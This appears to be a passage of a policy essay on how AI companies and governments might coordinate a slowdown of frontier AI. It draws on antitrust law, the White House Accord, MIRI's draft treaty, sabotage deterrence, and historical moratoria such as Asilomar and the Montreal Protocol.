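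After this refusal, the Columbia physicists abandoned their restraint and published their own results. On April 22 the Paris group published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

It is hard to tell which game the Paris group was playing. Its cable suggests an assurance game, since the group had evidence that others weren't keeping quiet. But Joliot-Curie also believed in open science and wanted credit for his discoveries, so he might have published whatever the Americans did. Szilard's plan to record submission dates would have protected that credit, but it couldn't change anyone's belief in openness.

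Secrecy worked much better in 1940. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, organised a committee that reviewed papers on fission for the journals and could ask them to delay publication. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper on what turned out to be the route to plutonium and held it back until 1946. Fermi and Szilard kept quiet about their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and chose heavy water, which was very scarce, for their reactors. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the Germans down.

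Because of the committee, physicists no longer had to guess whether others would publish. Coordination had also become much easier because Europe was at war. After France fell in June, two of Joliot-Curie's closest colleagues escaped to Britain and continued their work in secret. The group that had refused to join was no longer publishing, mainly because of the war rather than anyone's promise.

Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The secrecy was also part of a race, in which the Americans and British withheld results from Germany while continuing their own research. The secrecy is therefore better evidence that a group can limit how much others copy its work than that it can agree to stop the work.

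### What a usable promise has to state

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A promise also has to name the parties and the proof they will accept. The promises so far leave many of these open:

| | Trigger | Parties | Proof | Length | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A rival is close to AGI | Any careful project that shares OpenAI's values | Not stated | Left to each agreement | Not stated |
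| Hassabis, January 2026 | All the others are willing to pause | All big AI companies | Not stated | Until regulation and society catch up | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Others slow down or pause | Developers at or near the frontier | Systems that nobody has built yet | Temporary | Not stated |
| Anthropic's policy, if it has a clear lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will | Anthropic alone | A strong argument that it has contained the risk | Until it has the argument or loses the lead | Anthropic |

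A usable promise could be short. For example, Anthropic could offer that, starting on March 1, it would wait 60 days before using any new model in its research if OpenAI, Google and xAI did the same. Evaluators inside each company would check whether it was complying. The arrangement would last six months, but would end early if an agreed panel found that a company had broken it.

The starting date matters because if each company promises to stop only after the others have stopped, all of them can keep their promises while nobody slows down. A short pause also helps, because a company that ends up waiting alone loses weeks instead of years. That reduces the loss in the formula above, so a company can begin with less confidence in its rivals. Leaving out Chinese developers is reasonable as long as the pause stays well within the American lead of about six months.

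Legal risk may be one reason companies avoid such detail. A company that decides for itself whether to pause faces little of it, but Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal agreement to pause could break American competition law. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a court establish that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

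## Agreeing on a slower pace among companies

The leading American companies are so close together that if one slowed down alone, it would delay dangerous AI only slightly. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept to an agreed pace, none would have to fear that the other two were using the time to overtake it. The date of dangerous AI would then depend on the next developer behind them.

That developer might not be Chinese. Suppose one American company could build a dangerous system in month *T*, its two closest rivals in month *T* + 1.5, a fourth American company in month *T* + 4 and the best Chinese developer in month *T* + 6. If nobody else changes speed, the delay depends on who stops:

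| Who stops | Delay |
|---|---|
| The leader | 1.5 months |
| The leader and one close rival | 1.5 months |
| The three leading companies | 4 months |
| All four American companies | 6 months |

An agreement between two of the companies would delay dangerous AI no longer than one of them stopping alone, so each company that holds out has a lot of bargaining power. Nobody knows exactly how far behind the fourth American company is. Amazon seems to be about as far behind as the best Chinese developer, so leaving it out would probably reduce the delay only a little. Leaving out a company three months behind would halve the possible delay.

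Companies that slow down without stopping use up their lead more gradually. If they have 24 months of work left and the best Chinese developer has 30, they could work at 80% of their present speed and both would finish at the same time. With the same six-month lead but only 12 months of work left, they could slow to 67%. They could slow down more if the Chinese developer also slowed because it had less to copy. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

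### From Amodei's essay to the White House Accord

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on the morning of September 12. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.
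2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The companies and governments could take these steps in any order. The limits in the second step would slow the American companies together, but the plan doesn't give a figure for them.

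An hour later Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed early that afternoon that the companies needed to pace the frontier. Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of these endorsements included a speed or a date. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

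The Republican leadership wanted the companies to deal with the problem themselves. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and called safety a corporate responsibility. Kevin Hassett said the administration would like the private sector to run any slowdown.

On September 29 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

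- controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports

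The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. The Accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, or name a level of capability at which a company has to stop. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off approach to AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

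The outside audits resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators but are less useful for pacing. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended and reports to that company's own board, so OpenAI can't learn from Google's audit whether Google has slowed down. Nvidia signed, but it sells chips to most of the others and earns more when they race. Amazon didn't sign, and no Chinese company took part. Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

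In November, Amodei listed five principles for a law he wanted Congress to pass: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two would limit speed directly, through his 60 to 90 day waiting period and a government power to block risky training. Such a law would go much further than the Accord. It would also cover companies that didn't want to join, and companies wouldn't have to promise each other anything.

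### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Promises between competitors are a legal problem because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. As Felstead explains, an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

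Courts have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements to slow down a technology, because they can harm the public as well as protect it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers had agreed to share patents and, according to the government, to delay installing the equipment. They settled without admitting guilt.

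Arguing that competition is dangerous may not help companies defend an agreement to slow down in court. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because most of the people at risk aren't buying or selling anything. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry about years of litigation and triple damages even if they think the company would eventually win.

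The risk depends on the form of the arrangement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead ranks several versions of this scheme, from companies acting separately to a formal agreement. The table adds two routes through Congress.

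| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | A company may end up waiting alone |
| Each company hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Medium | One company's failed test still stops the others' work |
| The companies promise each other to pause | High | A court could end the pause and award damages |
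| The companies jointly ask Congress for a law | Low, because the law protects lobbying | Nobody has to slow down until it passes |
| A law requires them all to slow down | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

A company's public conditional commitment falls somewhere between acting alone and making a formal agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. The company's chief executive had explained on a public call with analysts how it would raise prices if its only rival competed less aggressively. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not accepted. A public offer to wait 60 days if three named rivals do the same has a similar form, though a very different purpose.

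Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Their complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman then wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

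The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The case looks fairly weak on the public evidence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, because rivals can behave alike without one. None of the four companies has publicly promised the others to develop AI at any particular speed. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, although working together on safety isn't the same as agreeing to slow down. Even a weak case can make coordination harder, because in an assurance game each company needs to convince the others that it would stop if they did, and its lawyers may now advise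 it to say less.

### Ways around the competition problem

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed that request as moat-digging (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing he would agree to an exemption in "no world". Saunders wrote that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but that week the House leadership instead scheduled a vote on who pays for data centres' electricity connections.

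The White House's encouragement doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had fixed prices, ruling that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. The Accord therefore wouldn't protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pace.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. He is probably right about testing methods and security, but the existing tools fit a slowdown less well:

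- The Justice Department can write a letter stating that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. This wouldn't stop consumers or state governments from suing.
- Companies that register a research joint venture are no longer liable for triple damages. But the law generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, which is what a pause would do.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

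The last of these is the most promising, since it could cover actual limits on development and wouldn't need a new law. But a federal official would have to find that the agreement served national defence, and this administration has shown little interest in supervising a slowdown. The Justice Department and the FTC are also reviewing their guidance on agreements between competitors, and Felstead suggests they could use it to explain which safety arrangements they would judge by weighing benefits and harms. He considers a legal duty to stop at defined capability thresholds the cleanest solution, because companies would then stop without making an agreement that might count as a conspiracy.

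### Regulatory capture and the protection of incumbents

The night Amodei's essay was published, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape regulation in their own interest. He has made the same charge against Amodei's November plan. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of Big Tech share the suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

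Companies could profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose three companies share $60 billion a year in revenue equally, and each spends $15 billion of its share on trying to overtake the other two, leaving it with $5 billion. If all three halve this spending and their revenues stay the same, each has $12.5 billion left, but their customers get worse models than they otherwise would. The companies' enthusiasm for an agreement is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous. A rule requiring them to spend the savings on safety research could remove much of this gain.

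In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He doesn't think the industry can police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

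This is a good objection to a private agreement or to the Accord, but it supports the law Amodei now wants. His terms also don't look like those of a company seeking capture, which would more likely want one weak federal law that overrides the states and limits its liability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law shouldn't protect companies from being sued for harm. The request for a broad antitrust exemption fits Sacks's account better than these terms do.

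Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models slows the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up. Requiring audits and embedded evaluators favors large companies, which can afford them more easily. Some bills therefore apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, though Lawfare reports that start-ups say the bills would still burden them.

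A revenue threshold also leaves out some of the companies an agreement most needs to cover. A well-funded research company such as Ineffable Intelligence could train very capable models for years before it had much revenue. A threshold based on computing power would cover such a company once it could affect the date of dangerous AI, and would still exempt most start-ups.

Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He is right about measures a company can take by itself, and Anthropic has since taken some. Companies don't need a waiver to improve their security, let evaluators in or publish their plans. But slowing down alone gains only a few weeks, and companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking the Sherman Act. The administration has in effect told them to coordinate while opposing the exemption that would make that legally safe. Ford,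 Honda, BMW and Volkswagen faced a similar problem in 2019 after they accepted stricter emission limits from California than the first Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it about five months later without taking action.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists voluntarily halted some experiments in 1974 without a law or an exemption. They had recently learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, since the usual laboratory species, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

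The moratorium lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows, nobody broke it. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still banned a few of the most dangerous ones.

Any good molecular biology laboratory in America or Europe could have gone ahead with the experiments, since the methods were cheap and published. But a scientist who did so would have gained little more than an early paper, and would have angered some colleagues. Those who waited could do almost any other experiment in the meantime, and they weren't giving up the work indefinitely, because the letter had also called for an international meeting early the next year. The scientists most likely to do the experiments first had signed the letter themselves. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer,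 who had developed the main method, and Berg, who had already postponed a similar experiment of his own.

The funders supported the moratorium. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, set up an advisory committee within months, as the letter had asked. Britain's Medical Research Council told its own scientists to observe the moratorium. The NIH didn't have to punish anyone during the moratorium, but when it issued detailed rules in 1976, it made following them a condition of its grants. The rules didn't bind companies that paid for their own research, though most said they would comply.

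Compliance became harder once there was a prize to win. In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. Its researchers used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had misunderstood its status, destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The episode became public that autumn and led to a Senate hearing.

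AI companies are more like the insulin researchers than the biologists of 1974, because they would be giving up progress on their main product and their investors want them to go faster. The closest equivalent to the NIH is a supplier they all depend on, such as Nvidia or a large cloud company, which could refuse chips to a developer that broke the agreement. But suppliers would lose sales, and a joint refusal to supply would raise its own antitrust problems. The biologists' experience is a better argument for a short, narrow pause with a fixed end date, such as a shared waiting period of a few months, than for a long halt.

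The moratorium also depended on scientists whose work was mostly public. Soviet biologists came to Asilomar, but their government was then starting Biopreparat, a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Nobody at the meeting could have checked for it, and Western governments learned its size only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

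## Agreeing on a slower pace among states

If every American developer stopped, the best Chinese developer would set the date of dangerous AI, which would arrive about six months later than otherwise. No American law could prevent that. If China stopped too, the date would depend on whichever country came next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

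An agreement between states delays dangerous AI only if it meets four conditions:

- Every state that could soon build a dangerous system belongs to it, or the members can keep outsiders from building one.
- Each of these states would rather wait together than race.
- The members detect cheating before the cheat can finish building the system.
- Staying out costs a state more than joining.

Full membership matters more for an AI agreement than for most other treaties. A climate agreement that covers 90% of emissions achieves most of what full coverage would, but an AI agreement that leaves out a country able to build a dangerous system in a year delays dangerous AI by at most a year.

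Members must also be able to detect and stop cheating before the cheater profits from it. Suppose a state that cheats in secret needs nine months to build a dangerous system, and the other members need six months to notice and two more to stop it. They would succeed with a month to spare, but would be a month late if the cheating state needed only seven months.

### How the Montreal Protocol made countries want to join

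The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some environmental treaties work and many don't. In a simple version of Barrett's model, ten countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Cutting costs a country 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten cut, each gains 15, but a country that cuts alone loses 3.

The only stable treaty has three members. Each gets 6 in benefits and gives up 5 by cutting, a net gain of 1. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing to cut, so they stop too, and the country that left loses its net gain. A fourth country would rather stay out, because it already gets 6 without cutting and would net only 3 after joining. The treaty achieves 30% of what full cooperation would. If the benefit of each cut doubles to 4, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, and the share falls to 20%, so treaties in this model fall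 furthest short of full cooperation when there is most to gain.

Members can change this by refusing to trade with outsiders. Suppose each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 1. With the original numbers, joining lowers a country's payoff by 3 on balance, so once four countries have joined, the rest do better by joining too. When every country has joined, there are no outsiders left to punish, and the trade restrictions no longer lower anyone's payoff.

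Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 agreed to cut their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, products that contained them. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so outsiders faced a large closed market from the start. South Korea joined in 1992, at least partly because of the trade restrictions. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had set up a fund to help pay for substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

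Other factors besides the restrictions contributed to this success. The US government had estimated that the cuts would be worth their cost to Americans even if no other country made any, and the largest producer, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.

Members of an AI agreement could forbid the sale of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to countries outside it, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs and refrigerators with non-members. A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of both. Losing access would hurt most countries badly, but it would hurt China less because China is building its own chip industry.

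A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could gain only a modest business in CFCs, whereas one that stays out of an AI agreement might expect a decisive military advantage, which no loss of trade would outweigh. So while trade restrictions can bring in reluctant followers, the United States and China would have to want the delay themselves.

Detection was also slow under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The ozone layer could survive six years of cheating, but the American lead in AI is only about six months, so cheating on an AI agreement would have to be detected much faster.

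### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted the full text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The main limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
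| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition has to approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for prohibition. A laboratory with 16 chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without anyone noticing, but would struggle to carry out a prohibited one.

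Better algorithms can make up for smaller training runs, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call this ban unfortunate but necessary. They think states could enforce it through intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

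The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. They could attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join would face controls on chip exports, then economic sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects. The restrictions might end once researchers had solved alignment problems for years and broadly agreed on which methods work.

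Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early, though many people would prefer to wait until the danger is closer. They say that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that stopping late makes enforcement harder. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors only need to prevent large training runs. Once one exists, they also have to prevent anyone from running copies of it, which requires far more intrusive checks.

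They admit that the plan has major drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, the world would lose some benefits of better AI, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. They answer the last objection by arguing that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because a reader who doubts that would see new surveillance powers with little benefit in return.

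On paper, the draft does well on three of the four conditions. It aims to include or suppress every capable state, provides several ways to detect cheating, and puts states that stay out at a disadvantage. It doesn't yet meet the remaining condition, that both leading states prefer waiting. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with smaller steps, such as openness about AI projects, and building up to the full agreement.

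### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

In Lifland's account of the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, for which MIRI's draft is one of the group's two models. It would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

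Under this plan, the United States uses up its lead while it negotiates. If China keeps its present speed, six months of talks would use up the whole lead and leave none for the slow development that is supposed to follow. If China slows down because it has less to copy, as the group expects, the talks could last about a year. The United States could announce that it would resume development after three months, but then China could wait out the three months.

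The great powers tried something similar with nuclear tests. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors, yet the pause lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and about two months later exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It didn't cover underground tests, mainly because the three countries couldn't agree on inspections, and France and China refused to sign.

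A pause between enemies can evidently hold for years without a treaty. But both sides already had enough weapons to deter an attack, so neither risked everything by waiting. The talks also took nearly five years, far longer than the American lead in AI would last.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without any agreement. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon be able to deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are describing a situation and suggesting how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks.

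A state might fear that a rival will use a powerful AI against it or lose control of one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the state's response could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone might deter states from provocative projects.

The prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 10 if both stop, 12 if it races alone and 1 if both race shows how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose successful sabotage reduces the payoff from racing alone from 12 to 1. If sabotage works with probability σ, racing alone pays

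12 − 11σ

which is less than 10 once σ is above about 18%. A threat that usually fails could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Different payoffs would give a different threshold.

This assumes that the other state notices the project in time and is willing to risk retaliation. During the Cold War, both sides could recognise a nuclear attack. States would find it much harder to agree on which training run is too dangerous. A state that guesses wrong might start a war over an ordinary model, and one that waits for certainty might act too late.

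Past sabotage has delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret weapons programme. A large data centre is at least as easy to find as a reactor, but its owner can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere, and the researchers would still have everything they had learned before an attack.

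MIRI's plan also includes sabotage, which members could use against a dangerous project if sanctions failed. The treaty would specify beforehand which projects might provoke an attack, and its inspectors could show that a suspicious data centre was harmless. Deterrence without a treaty lacks both advantages, but states can start it without signing anything. Deterrence is probably more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

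### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, mainly citing competition with China. On September 13, he told journalists that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. Two weeks later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise argued that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

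A large lead is a strange reason not to slow down at all. If the United States is far ahead, it can slow down for a while and stay ahead. Trump's argument would be stronger if the lead were only a few weeks.

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk, though. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks excluded chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By September 26, both governments had announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

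Bessent said in a November speech that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

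Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In a speech at the same summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could stifle AI.

An incident channel can't delay dangerous AI by itself, but an alert about a frightening incident could raise a government's estimate of the risk. A more worried government needs less trust in its rival before it will stop. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks significant cooperation is unlikely until something like this happens.

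China's official statements are friendlier to cooperation but also promise no slowdown. In July Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. According to the Chinese account of a September meeting, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he proposed that China and the United States continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In Shenzhen he urged them to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism. A government can support all of this while its companies develop AI as fast as they can.

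China's Foreign Ministry came closest to responding to Amodei's essay when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called on September 14 for "open and inclusive development" of AI and warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presents Guo's remarks as a response to the idea of a slowdown. But according to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. If so, Guo was rejecting that claim, and Beijing has not clearly rejected a slowdown.

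Both articles appeared in the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's main paper, and the analysts they quote are much more hostile than the ministry. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that American companies wanted others to slow down "while they keep running". Another analyst said the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term technical lead into a lasting barrier. These opinions show what editors at a state newspaper will print, but they don't commit the government to anything.

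The suspicion has some basis. In the essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also supported export controls on chips and stronger measures against distillation, and wrote that democratic countries must keep their lead. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Amodei wanted China to accept second place permanently. American critics also doubt the companies' motives, and *Global Times* quotes one of them, David Sacks, approvingly.

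### Whether export controls help

American export controls limit which AI chips China can buy. In November, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules that week, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

Controls can lengthen the American lead, but only over time. Suppose the leading American company needs 24 more months to build a dangerous system and the best Chinese developer needs 30. If the controls make the Chinese developer 20% slower, it needs 37.5 months, and the lead grows from 6 months to 13.5. If the developers instead need only 6 and 12 months, the same controls extend the lead from 6 months to just 9.

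A longer lead doesn't delay dangerous AI unless somebody uses it to slow down. In the first example, the American company still builds its system in month 24. The controls could even bring the date forward, because while chips are scarce, American companies can buy some that Nvidia would otherwise sell to China. Amodei is at least consistent, since he wants both the controls and a slowdown that uses the lead they create. The Trump administration wants the controls without the slowdown, which makes it less likely that China sets the date but doesn't give safety researchers more time.

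The main objection to controls is that they weaken the trust an agreement needs. A country under sanctions has reason to suspect that any proposal to slow down is another attempt to contain it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles to cooperation. Supporters of controls could reply that China has more reason to negotiate if it expects to lose the race.

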